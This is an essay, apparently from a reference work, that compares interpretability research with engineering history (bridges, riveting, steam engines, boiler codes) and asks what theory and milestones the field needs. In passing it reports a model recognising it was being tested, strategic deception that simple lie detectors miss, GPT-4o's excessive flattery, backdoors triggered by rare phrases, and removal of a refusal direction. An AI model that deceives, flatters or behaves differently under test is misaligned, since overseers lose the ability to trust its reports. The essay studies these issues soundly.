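The iron railway bridge over the River Dee, which collapsed in 1847, also relied on the assumption that a design proven at one size would work at a larger one. According to *Design Complacency* (Velez, 2013), its engineer, Robert Stephenson, first planned five arched spans on heavy masonry piers, but the riverbed couldn't support them, so he changed to three spans of about 98 feet. Cast iron was too brittle to cast in lengths of more than 35 feet, so each girder was made of three pieces bolted end to end and strengthened with wrought-iron rods.

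Engineers had built such bridges since about 1830. Petroski explains in *Why Things Break* (2007) that engineers made the spans longer and the safety factors lower because the bridges had served well. A safety factor is the load that would break a structure divided by the load it has to carry. The Dee bridge's iron girders had a safety factor of about 1.5 on their own, and Stephenson couldn't calculate exactly how much the rods added. His formula for the breaking load came from tests on much shorter girders.

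Galileo's argument applied to these girders. A loaded girder bends, which stretches its lower half, and cast iron is weak when stretched, so whether the girder stands depends on its strength. Scaling a 35-foot girder up to 98 feet with the same proportions would multiply the stress from its own weight by 2.8. A railway bridge also carries heavy trains that come and go, whereas a cathedral mostly carries its own steady weight. After the accident, a royal commission tested full-size girders and confirmed that repeated loading weakened them.

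*Success Syndrome*, another account of the collapse, warns that scaling up a successful design can also make a hidden weakness dominant. The Dee bridge's floor rested on one side of each girder and twisted it, whereas the foundry had tested the girders with symmetrical loads. Engineers still disagree about whether the bridge collapsed because of this twisting or because a crack grew from a decorative moulding as trains passed.

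There had been warnings. A girder cracked before the bridge was finished, which Stephenson blamed on a casting defect, and painters measured sags of several inches under passing trains. But the bridge had passed its official test, in which three linked trains crossed it, and six more trains crossed safely on the day it fell. That afternoon workers added about 18 tons of stone to protect the timbers from fire. The next train brought down a span, and five people died.

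Several leading engineers supported Stephenson at the inquest, according to Grace's Guide. When he offered to alter the bridge to reassure the public, the foreman of the jury replied that he would not travel over it. The jury feared that about a hundred similar bridges were unsafe.

Stephenson was more careful when he had no earlier design to copy. For the Britannia Bridge, he planned wrought-iron tubes spanning 450 feet and large enough for trains to run through. Vincenti recounted in a 1997 interview that Stephenson and his colleagues tested the new form and found that its top tended to buckle, a problem nobody had studied. At the Dee, such experiments had seemed unnecessary because earlier bridges had succeeded.

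### From the riveter's hands to a standard

In the 1930s, aluminium aeroplanes became fast enough for protruding rivet heads to matter, so manufacturers began to set the heads level with the skin, in cone-shaped recesses. *Invention of Flush Riveting*, an amateur aircraft builder's summary of Vincenti's chapter, names Douglas, Northrop and Curtiss-Wright among the companies that developed the technique. Head angles ranged from 78 to 130 degrees before 100 became standard. *Flush Riveting Considerations for Quantity Production* (Berlin, 1939) concentrated on the tools that factories would need, leaving aside strength and aerodynamics.

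People could use some of the knowledge but couldn't fully put it into words. For example, engineers couldn't write down a riveter's feel for pressure, but they could measure its results.

Lundquist and Gottlieb (1942), in *A Study of the Tightness and Flushness of Machine-Countersunk Rivets for Aircraft*, compared five methods of riveting. They measured how far each head stood above or below the metal sheet before the rivet was driven. Heads that started below the surface ended up almost level with it, but the joint began to slip permanently under very small loads. Heads that started above the surface made tight joints but still stuck out afterwards. A riveter who aimed for a smooth finish could therefore produce a loose joint that looked perfect. Lundquist and Gottlieb's solution was to drive a slightly raised rivet and then mill off the excess.

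They also acknowledged that they had tested the method that produced their tightest joints only for head angles up to 82 degrees, because at 100 degrees they couldn't fill the holes consistently. *Mechanical Properties of Flush-Riveted Joints* reports a larger set of tests, on 865 specimens. Dimpled joints, in which the sheet is pressed into a recess instead of cut, were generally the strongest, but their strength depended greatly on details of construction.

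According to the online archive AirCorps Library, the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics issued a two-part guide to aircraft riveting in 1943. Riveters still needed skill to follow written instructions. *Drilling Rivet Holes*, a Navy training text, gives 100 degrees as the standard for all Navy aircraft and warns that a riveter without considerable skill will damage the metal.

### What makes a rule dependable

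Neither the masons nor Stephenson had a full theory of their structures, and both could point to earlier successes. The masons' rule was more dependable because they used it well inside the range where it worked. If a rule's range is stated, users can tell when they are leaving it. Knowing the reason for the limit is even more useful. Someone who knows that the rope method protects against instability can see that it won't help with a girder that might snap.

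Users of a rule of thumb also need a record of failures, because successes don't show how close a structure came to breaking. Among the railway bridges built since 1830, those that could carry only slightly more than their load looked as safe as those that could carry four times their load. A safety margin gives some protection against what the record leaves out, but engineers gradually reduced this margin as the bridges kept standing.

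Finally, someone has to pass the rule on. Masons taught theirs by word of mouth, and the rules were lost when builders switched to iron and steel. According to Hammack, historians have pieced them together only in the last fifty years, from fifteenth-century pamphlets and measurements of cathedrals. The riveters' methods lasted better because engineers had tested them and put them into manuals.

### Interpretability's rules

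Google DeepMind's interpretability team has published several of its working rules, and others appear in surveys and experimental papers.

| Rule | Source | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Try prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning before anything more complex | Google DeepMind | Tasks on which researchers can measure success |
| If you know what you are looking for, build a dataset for it; use a sparse autoencoder to find the unexpected | Google DeepMind | Stated in the rule |
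| Stop open-ended exploration after two weeks and look for a task that tests the findings | Google DeepMind | The team's own target, which it expects to vary for others |
| Compare a circuit with random sets of parts of the same size | Barez and colleagues | Mahale found sizes at which one such comparison stops working |
| Use the Jacobian lens between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the model | Gurnee and colleagues | Measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
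| Give a dictionary ten times as large about four times as much training text | OpenAI's scaling study | Based on reconstruction error, not usefulness |
| Try several steering strengths and keep the best | *AxBench* | Two Gemma models, with another model scoring the answers |

The advice on steering strength replaces a rule with a search, which works only if the user has a way to score the results.

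The rule for the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, is a proportion, like the masons' rule. Suppose the lens becomes readable at layer 38 of a 100-layer model. If the unreadable part is the same share of every model, the lens will become readable at about layer 15 of a 40-layer model. If it is always the same number of layers, the 40-layer model will be unreadable until layer 38. Huerta could explain why a fraction of the span works for larger arches, but there is no equivalent explanation for the lens, so researchers would have to measure the readable range in models of several depths. Until then, a cautious analyst could leave a margin, as the masons did, by starting about 65 per cent of the way through, as far as possible from both ends of the readable range.

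### Testing "start simple"

Good evidence supports the advice to start with simple methods. In the comparisons described earlier, probes, varied prompts and a simple steering direction matched or beat more complex tools.

The rule of trying more complex methods only after a simple one fails can mislead when the simple one only appears to succeed. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ordinary alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour. Someone following the rule might have stopped there, unaware that the model had recognised that it was being tested. Google DeepMind describes a similar problem, in which a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", does very well on a benchmark but misses strategic deception.

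Another case is circuit discovery, where fast approximate algorithms are the simple choice. But one that Makou and colleagues tested usually found circuits that recovered far less of the model's accuracy than those found by a slower method. Both methods produce a circuit, so an analyst who didn't check its accuracy wouldn't notice the shortfall.

Google DeepMind notes that further training or better data is often enough to solve a problem, but that researchers find it very difficult to build tests realistic enough to go undetected by a model that checks for them. The evidence supports the narrower rule of starting with the simplest method whose failure you would notice.

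### Testing "compare with chance"

Any change to a model's activations can have side effects. Google DeepMind calls ruling them out a core difficulty when researchers try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. If adding the praise direction changes a film review, the analyst should check whether a random direction of the same length changes it too. For circuits, the equivalent check uses a random set of parts.

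Mahale's study of GPT-2 small shows the value and limits of this check. Among circuits of equal size, those the algorithms found gave conflicting claims less often than random ones, so they contained some information about the model. But when Mahale mixed the sizes, random circuits appeared more stable. Any random set of at least 1,000 connections, about 3 per cent of the total, touched every component and therefore always produced the same claim, so we cannot learn anything about a circuit that large from the stability of its claim.

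A rule needs a range like this one, with a reason for its limit. A model with more components would probably have a different limit, and an analyst who knew the reason could find it by drawing random sets and counting the components they touched.

Chance is also an easy standard to beat. In *AxBench*, sparse autoencoder features detected concepts much better than guessing would, but not as well as counting words. To judge whether a tool is worth using, an analyst therefore needs to compare it with a simple alternative as well as with chance. Masons similarly combined rules, using some about the quality of the stone to adjust the thickness of a wall.

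### How the know-how travels

Interpretability researchers pass on some of what they know through software. TransformerLens, an open-source library, lets a user record and alter a language model's activations with a few lines of code, and SAELens helps people train and use sparse autoencoders. Users need less skill with these libraries, but each default setting is a rule of thumb, and a newcomer may accept it without learning which models it suits.

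Notebooks, which combine explanations with runnable code, show more of the reasoning. The worked examples from Barez and colleagues are notebooks. Courses such as ARENA, which trains people for technical AI safety work, also teach through coding exercises. But an exercise has to work, so its author will usually choose a model and behaviour for which the method succeeds, and students may finish the course without seeing the method fail.

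Mentoring can fill that gap. MATS, a training programme, pairs new researchers with experienced ones, who can point out that a result looks too good or that a feature's label is too neat. Google DeepMind lists "tastes" alongside skills and tools as things interpretability researchers can bring to other problems. This taste resembles the riveters' feel and is just as hard to write down. Many researchers learned how sparse autoencoders go wrong, and some of that experience may be lost if they move to other tools without recording it.

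A handbook would state where each rule of thumb works and where it fails, next to the instructions for using it. Researchers already have enough evidence to draft an entry for a probe that detects harmful requests.

| Part of the entry | What it could contain today |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Detecting a kind of request that the user can define with labelled examples |
| Tested range | A nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, about 4,000 training examples, and unfamiliar requests from other datasets |
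| Known failures | The probe can learn accidents in the data, such as question marks that appear only in harmless requests; a direction that detects a concept well may steer badly |
| Margin | Not established; test on requests from a new source before use |
| Procedure | A notebook that gives the layer, labels and settings |

Barez and colleagues have assembled much of the material for such a handbook. Their survey of about 180 pages includes practical recommendations for sparse autoencoders and a section on when probing is appropriate. It also marks which of the representative works in its overview of methods have been formally published. To fill in the margin for the probe, people would need to test the probe on larger models and different kinds of requests, and add every result to the entry, including failures.

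## Must a theory come first?

A handbook of rules with known limits would help people inspect models that resemble the ones the rules were tested on. Machine-learning researchers have long disagreed about whether they also need a theory of why neural networks behave as they do. The best-known argument about this took place in December 2017.

### The alchemy dispute

That month Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper that had stood the test of time. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post about the dispute, explains that he made the comparison because researchers were using more and more tricks that worked well but that they barely understood.

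Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called Rahimi's criticism insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers have almost always built a device before anyone had a theory of it, and gave the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as examples. He wrote that blaming the field for its lack of theory was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". He thought theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only when it becomes useful. He also considered Rahimi's attitude dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years when nobody could guarantee that training would succeed, even though it did in practice.

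But Rahimi's call for rigour was more for better experiments than for mathematics, as he and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments, as physicists do, instead of just trying things until a benchmark score improved. For example, designers adjust a network until the standard training algorithm can fit it, so a faster algorithm may do worse on new data and make the standard one look better than it is.

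One of their own examples, which seemed to show how fragile the algorithm was, turned out to be an ordinary bug. A small change in rounding had ruined a training run. A colleague found that the change had rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1, which made the software divide by zero.

LeCun's history doesn't answer the request for better experiments, but it does bear on whether interpretability has to wait for a theory.

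### Steam before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum this left. Newcomen had no theory of heat, but seventeenth-century experimenters had already shown that the atmosphere exerts pressure.

In the 1760s James Watt, an instrument maker, found that a model of this engine wasted most of its steam reheating a cylinder that the spray had just cooled. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel, which kept the cylinder hot and more than halved the coal needed. Watt and his assistant John Southern later developed the indicator, in which a pencil plots the steam's pressure against the piston's position. The area under the line gives the work done on the piston, so engineers could calculate the work without knowing what heat was. Michigan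 Tech's *From Atmospheric Engines to Thermodynamics* (2018) describes how they measured the area by dividing the diagram into thin vertical bands and adding up their heights. If the pressure averages 150,000 pascals while the piston sweeps out 0.1 cubic metres, the steam does 15,000 joules of work, enough to raise about 1.5 tonnes of water by a metre.

They also shared their results. From 1811, Joel Lean, a Cornish mine manager, published a monthly report on the county's pumping engines that described each engine's design and how much water the engine raised per bushel of coal. Average performance roughly tripled by the 1840s. Builders learned that high-pressure steam saved fuel, but they disagreed about why.

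In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, asked whether such improvements had a limit. He imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to return heat to the boiler. If some other engine got more work from the same heat, it could drive the ideal engine backwards, restore all the heat and still have work left over. That would be perpetual motion, so no engine can beat the ideal one, whether it uses steam, air or anything else. Carnot wrongly believed that heat was an indestructible fluid, but his conclusion survived when Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson rebuilt the theory around 1850. In modern terms:

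maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the condenser ÷ temperature of the boiler)

Temperatures are in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. With a boiler at 373 K (100 °C) and a condenser at 313 K (40 °C), no engine can turn more than 1 − 313/373, or 16 per cent, of the heat into work. Heating the boiler to 453 K raises the limit to 31 per cent. High-pressure steam is hotter, so this helps explain its success.

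Builders had improved engines for a century without this formula. The formula added knowledge about engines that nobody had built. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel designed an engine starting from thermodynamics, although it ran only after he gave up his original plan. Even with the theory, engineers needed measurements. Tomar (2026), drawing on the historian David Channell, notes in *Engineering Theories Within Carnapian Received View* that William Rankine's engineering science combined the formal laws of heat with experimental data on steam.

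### LeCun's other examples

LeCun's other examples also hold up, but only for particular theories. In each case, the inventors could draw on some earlier science.

| Device | Theory that came later | What people already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Thermodynamics | Experiments on air pressure |
| Telescope (1608) | Kepler's theory of combined lenses (1611) | The geometry of light rays |
| Aeroplane (1903) | Bryan's equations of motion (1911) | Cayley's separation of lift from thrust |
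| Radio (1890s) | Shannon's information theory (1948) | Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves |
| Electronic computer (1940s) | Most of computer science | Turing's mathematical account of computation (1936) |

Vincenti said in a 1997 interview that it is hard to find cases where people worked out the theory well before the practice. *Science, Technology, and the Science-Technology Relationship* (Radder, 2019) mentions the possible reply that many of the standard examples of practice preceding theory date from the eighteenth century or earlier. The turbojet, a later technology prompted by aerodynamic theory, fits this reply.

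Radder also discusses the philosopher Mario Bunge's argument about telescopes. Telescope makers treat light as travelling in straight lines, which is not strictly true, and rely on skill in grinding lenses. A telescope that works therefore can't prove the theory behind it, and the same is true of a steering direction.

### Theories that engineers made for themselves

In LeCun's argument, scientists supply theory after engineers have finished. But engineers also develop theories, and Vincenti's main example is control-volume analysis.

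Gray (2008), in *Why the Balance Principle Should Replace the Reynolds Transport Theorem*, defines a control volume as a region of space that an analyst isolates in imagination to make a problem easier. The analyst records what flows in and out. In a steady flow, with no other forces acting on the fluid:

force on the fluid = momentum leaving per second − momentum entering per second

Suppose a jet of water hits a flat plate at 10 metres a second, bringing 10 kilograms of water every second. The jet carries 10 × 10 = 100 units of momentum into the control volume each second. The water then spreads sideways along the plate, so it leaves with no momentum in its original direction. The plate must therefore push back on the water with a force of 100 newtons. The analyst can find this force without working out the complicated flow near the plate.

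Daniel Bernoulli solved this problem in 1738, but according to Gray's summary of Vincenti, people used the method only for isolated problems until about 1910. Ludwig Prandtl, a German engineering scientist, applied it systematically in a 1913 handbook article, and professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did much to generalise it after 1945.

Physicists had little use for control-volume analysis because it contains no new physics and leaves out the details they wanted to explain. In a jet engine example from FAMU-FSU College of Engineering lecture slides, the method gives the engine's total thrust, but finding the flow over each blade requires differential equations, which describe the fluid point by point. An engineer choosing an engine for an aeroplane mostly needs the thrust. Vincenti, quoted in LibreTexts, calls the method "bookkeeping" for engineers and adds that it helps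 them recognise a familiar problem when it looks unfamiliar.

Interpretability researchers have a bookkeeping method too. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, so an analyst can split a feature's final score into contributions from different layers. A praise score of 5 might consist of 1 from the early layers, 3 from the middle and 1 from the late ones. But switching off the middle layers may not reduce the score to 2, because later layers sometimes compensate. Google DeepMind lists this self-repair among the obstacles to understanding models completely. Nobody has found a law for the effects of a network's parts equivalent to the conservation of momentum that fluid engineers can rely on.

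Engineers also have to test whether a theory is useful for design. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes one such test from the 1940s. A new theory predicted that a triangular wing for supersonic flight would have less drag if its thickest part was near the front. Vincenti's team built two wings, and the one with its thickest part farther forward had more drag. To find out why, they coated both wings with a liquid that dried faster where the air was turbulent, then dusted them with talcum powder, which stuck to the areas that were still wet. Air flowed smoothly over about three quarters of the wing with less drag, but only a quarter of the other. The theory left out friction, and the shape that reduced drag from air pressure also made the flow turbulent, which increased friction.

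### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

In December 2025, interpretability researchers had their own version of the 2017 dispute. Google DeepMind's team, led by Neel Nanda, had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now recommends choosing a long-term goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests, and then a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that stands in for the goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had made progress on the real problem.

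The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the chance that human-level AI will arrive within two to five. It also argues that even long projects go faster with regular feedback. Its approach allows for theory, because a proxy task can test a prediction. For example, if a model's refusals depend on one direction in its activations, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests.

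Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, so researchers need knowledge that carries over to them. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works can't tell when the fix will fail, but knowing why it works would give them a better chance of noticing which changes would break it.

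Gao's best evidence of progress comes from weight-sparse models. The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 has more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. In the sparse models, Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained those models from scratch to be interpretable, and Gao only guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. Gao also admits that researchers have to use weaker tests of understanding because every current method scores zero on the strictest ones they can devise.

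A commenter below the essay argues that nobody could hold all the details of a large model in mind. To be certain about one part, an analyst would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else that might change the answer. If the aim is only a more reliable answer to a particular question, the ambitious programme starts to look like the pragmatic one. The commenter still accepts that much of the ambitious work is more likely to apply to very different future systems. This expectation is reasonable, but Gao supports it with analogies to software, not with a case where understanding one model's mechanism helped people predict how a very different model would behave.

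*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes a compromise in which an AI assistant is trained to understand the model. In one design, part of the assistant compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another part must answer people's questions using only that list. The assistant might understand far more than its users do. They could check its answers about behaviour by experiment, but they would have to trust its answers about models they hadn't yet tested.

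### Are there compact mechanisms to find?

Gao's programme assumes that networks contain mechanisms simple enough for people to understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt this in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They regard AI models as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph that people can absorb takes up less than a kilobyte. They argue that if an explanation that short captured the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a much smaller model.

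This argument works against a short explanation of everything a model does, but not against short explanations of particular properties. A steam engine contains an enormous number of molecules, yet Carnot's limit on its efficiency depends on only two temperatures. The limit is worth knowing even though nobody could build an engine from it alone.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's better argument concerns rare cases. Much of a model's complexity may exist to handle situations that no simple rule covers, and those are often the dangerous ones. A summary that leaves them out doesn't help engineers find those dangers, just as Carnot's formula doesn't help them find a weak seam in a boiler.

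Hendrycks and Hiscott also review a decade of disappointing results. In a 2021 study, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished with a different dataset. In 2023 Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks has worked on that approach, so he is not neutral, but Anthropic's later success with a single steering direction on Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly supports him.

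Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that people designed and built neural networks, so these should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. This is a reason to keep trying, though it doesn't show that simple mechanisms exist. Potts argues more convincingly that analysis is useful. For example, researchers who studied how language models represent word order found better ways to represent it, which helped models handle much longer texts.

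Potts concedes that interpretability had no clear safety success by August 2025. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering that year, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit behind the flattery.

### What would a theory have to explain?

Simon and colleagues hope to settle some of these questions with a mathematical theory of how networks learn, which they call learning mechanics. They point to simplified networks that theorists can already solve exactly, and to methods for transferring some training settings from small models to large ones. They expect their theory and mechanistic interpretability to support each other, as physics and biology do. For example, theorists might explain why training produces features, and interpretability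 researchers might find structures for the theory to explain.

To support interpretability, a theory would have to establish when several common assumptions hold.

| Assumption | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Models store concepts as directions | Probes detect harmful requests almost perfectly, and steering along a direction can change behaviour | Some concepts seem to form curves, and a direction that detects a concept well may steer badly |
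| Each model has one natural set of features | Some features reappear in almost every training run of an autoencoder | Two dictionaries for the same Llama model shared only 30 per cent of their features |
| Separate parts produce separate behaviours | Weight-sparse models contain small circuits | Self-repair, and small networks in which many different circuits fit equally well |
| Findings carry over to larger models | Some measurements of autoencoders follow smooth scaling rules | In *AxBench*, the gap between prompting and autoencoders grew with the model |

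The evidence that models store concepts as directions is weaker than it looks, because a linear probe searches only for directions, even if the model stores the concept in another way. In 2024 Joshua Engels and others found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use the circle for calculations such as finding the day four days after Tuesday. An analyst who gave each day its own direction could detect all seven and still miss how the model calculates with them. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) suggests that researchers may need to rethink the basic units of their explanations, or let users question and edit models in ordinary language.

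A successful theory could still miss what auditors most want to find. Simon and colleagues aim to predict average behaviour and broad statistics, not worst cases, and they expect their theory to break down in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. A model with a backdoor triggered by one rare phrase may well be such a case.

### What is the theory for?

Researchers can build useful tools for today's models without a theory. Probes and steering already work on some tasks, and researchers can test them to find where they fail, much as Cornish engineers improved their engines by comparing coal consumption. When a new model resembles the old ones, an auditor can plant faults in a copy of it and measure the tools' performance again.

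A tool's past success is weak evidence that it will work on a new model if that model works differently, recognises the tests, or could do serious damage before anyone has a record of its failures. People then also need to know why the tool succeeded and whether the reason still applies. Cryptographers have faced the same problem: a cipher that nobody has broken may be secure, or it may not yet have met a good enough attacker, and people can't tell which from its record alone. The 2018 blog post on the dispute also likens cryptography before Claude Shannon and the inventors of public-key encryption to alchemy.

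The theory needed is probably much narrower than a full account of every mechanism. Carnot's limit applies even to engines nobody has built, and control-volume analysis gives a force without the details of the flow. For a probe, the equivalent might be a rule stating which changes in a model's training would leave the probe reliable. Researchers would still have to test that rule on new models, as Vincenti's team tested the theory of wings.

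Researchers may not have long to find such rules. More than a century passed between Newcomen's engine and Carnot's limit, but Google DeepMind's team is planning for the possibility of human-level AI within a few years. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on a huge amount of adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

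## What milestones would show that the field has matured?

People can call their work engineering long before that description is accurate. Programmers began calling theirs engineering in 1968, and decades later Mary Shaw was still asking whether it qualified.

### Software engineering

In October 1968, NATO's Science Committee held a conference in Garmisch, Germany, on the state of software. More than fifty people from eleven countries discussed missed schedules, unmet specifications and the reliability of systems that society increasingly depended on. Naur and Randell (1969) explain in their conference report, *Software Engineering*, that the planners chose the phrase "software engineering" to provoke. It implied that software makers needed the theoretical foundations and practical disciplines that established engineers already had.

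In 1990 Shaw judged that software engineering was not yet a true engineering discipline but could become one. A later version of the same article, *Prospects for an Engineering Discipline of Software* (Shaw, 2002), described the field's management processes, tools and design activities as still significantly different from older forms of engineering. InfoQ reported that by 2015 Shaw thought software was an engineering discipline in some respects, but that its practitioners couldn't consistently provide the quality the public expects of engineers. As evidence, Shaw cited failures such as a faulty update that destroyed a Japanese X-ray satellite and unexpected acceleration in Toyota cars, which led to a $1.6 billion payout.

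Individual techniques matured faster than the field as a whole. In 1985 Samuel Redwine and William Riddle traced the history of more than a dozen, including structured programming, compilers and the Unix operating system. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1998) reports that they found a technique usually took 15 to 20 years to go from an idea to being ready for wide use. The average was 17 years, and the range was 11 to 23.

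Those figures give a rough timetable for interpretability. Probes became popular from about 2015, so they would be ready for wide use in 2026 at the fastest rate and in 2032 at the average rate. Researchers first applied sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023, so the same rates give 2034 and 2040. The estimate is loose because Redwine and Riddle counted both single concepts and whole government standards as technologies, and all their cases began in the 1960s and 1970s.

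Who uses a technique also matters. Pfleeger draws on Everett Rogers's study of how innovations spread, in which the first 2.5 per cent of adopters are adventurous and the next 13.5 per cent follow them early. The next 34 per cent wait until a technique has worked elsewhere, and Pfleeger adds that training guides and simple interfaces help to persuade them. Redwine and Riddle counted a technique as popular once it had reached 40 per cent of its community, so many of these cautious adopters were using it by then. A tool that only interpretability researchers use is still far from that point.

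### One code, one inspector, one stamp

American boiler makers had a clearer measure of progress than programmers did, because anyone could count explosions. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the United States in the 1880s, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. About 100,000 were in service by 1890, so on average at least one in 500 exploded each year. Owners were also demanding higher pressures, and a typical engine went from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890.

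In March 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. The rules limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch and specified how plugs and rivets had to perform.

ASME's president, Edward Meier, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a common code in 1911. Manufacturers, users and government agencies helped write it, and ASME notes that a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the committee. The first edition, ASME's *Report of the committee to formulate standard specifications* (1914), had 114 pages and covered the construction of stationary boilers and their permitted operating pressures.

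Engineers could write such rules because they already knew how to calculate the answer. For a cylindrical shell:

allowable pressure = (strength of the steel × thickness of the plate × efficiency of the joint) ÷ (radius × safety factor)

The efficiency of the joint is the strength of the riveted seam as a share of that of solid plate. Suppose the steel breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, the plate is half an inch thick, the joint is 80 per cent efficient, the radius is 30 inches and the safety factor is 5. The allowable pressure is then (55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (30 × 5), or about 147 pounds per square inch. An inspector who found the boiler running at 160 could order the owner to reduce the pressure, and the owner could check the arithmetic.

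Many people opposed the code. Some manufacturers objected to any limit on pressure, and several railroad managers wanted different inspections for their own boilers. John Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade, accused ASME of spreading propaganda for state control and trying to sabotage his company.

ASME couldn't enforce its boiler code, so it depended on states and cities to adopt it as law. Even then, one state might refuse a boiler built in another because its officials couldn't tell whether the builder had followed the code. In December 1919, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, Carl Myers, and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. According to the National Board, Myers described its aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". From 1921, the board commissioned inspectors to a uniform standard. Manufacturers could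 register each boiler and file a report on how they built it. The board promised that no state need fear a counterfeit if the boiler carried the stamp, according to ES Magazine.

Forty-nine states have since adopted parts of the code. The stamp let a factory owner in one state rely on an inspection by a stranger in another. For interpretability, the equivalent would be a regulator accepting a model audit from a team it had never met, because it knew what the team had checked and how often such teams miss things.

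### Anthropic's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the best-known milestone for interpretability, the company's goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wants something like a brain scan for models that would look for tendencies to deceive or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and the model's general strengths and weaknesses.

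In the same essay, Amodei says he would "bet strongly" that interpretability can reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal must therefore be easier in some way, but Amodei doesn't define "reliably", "most" or "model problems". Without definitions, Anthropic and its critics could disagree about whether the same results met the goal.

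The inspection methods described earlier suggest defining a problem as reliably detectable if auditors find it at least 90 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence. *AuditBench*, the test with 14 planted behaviours, gives an auditor 64 attempts at each behaviour with each tool. If the attempts are treated as independent, the auditor would have to succeed in at least 62 of them to meet this definition.

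To show that most such behaviours are reliably detectable, an auditor would have to reach the 62-out-of-64 standard on at least 11 of 14 randomly selected ones. If only half of all such behaviours were reliably detectable, a random selection of 14 would include 11 or more detectable ones about 3 per cent of the time, and 10 or more about 9 per cent of the time.

The auditors would also have to examine sound models and raise few false alarms. To show that interpretability helped, they would have to do better than auditors who could only talk to the model.

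Published results in December 2026 fall well short of this standard. Even the agent's 60 successes in 64 attempts at one of the easier behaviours just miss the threshold, and it achieved those using only chat. With interpretability tools, it succeeded less than half the time on average, even on the models where the tools helped most.

Anthropic may be closer than these figures suggest. Its audits have found real problems, but nobody knows how many they missed. Anthropic has less than four weeks left if "by 2027" means the start of the year, and about a year if it means the end. The company could settle much of the argument by publishing the list of problems it has in mind and the detection rate it would accept before it reports any results.

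### A milestone for each kind of knowledge

Other proposals set standards for individual studies. Orgad and colleagues offer a six-step checklist: define a goal, identify the audience, propose concrete actions, test them, use realistic models and data, and judge success by practical results. Even if many papers passed this checklist, the field could still depend on exceptionally skilled researchers.

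Orgad and colleagues also cite a measure that applies to the whole field. In 2024 Marius Mosbach and others examined how researchers cite interpretability papers. They found that the papers had influenced how people think, but most citations didn't credit them with a change to a model's training, design or evaluation. Repeating the count every few years would show whether the share of citations that do is rising.

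The table below is this reference's own synthesis, with one milestone for each of Vincenti's six kinds of knowledge and one for methods. In most rows, someone other than the tool's inventors must take the decisive step, so that researchers can't meet the milestone by declaring their own field mature.

| Kind of knowledge | Milestone | What would not count |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | Rival groups use the same basic tool for a particular job and adopt one another's improvements to it | Many groups adopting a tool before anyone has shown that it does the job |
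| Criteria and specifications | A developer delays or changes a release because an interpretability test missed a threshold that the developer had published in advance | A system card that reports findings without saying which findings would have stopped the release |
| Theoretical tools | A theory predicts where a tool will fail on a new kind of model, and an independent test confirms it | An explanation of a failure that has already happened |
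| Quantitative data | Engineers choose a tool's settings from a table they did not make, and the tool performs within the table's stated margin of error | A ranking of tools |
| Practical considerations | Users report failures to a shared record, and the tool's instructions change as a result | A list of tips from the inventors |
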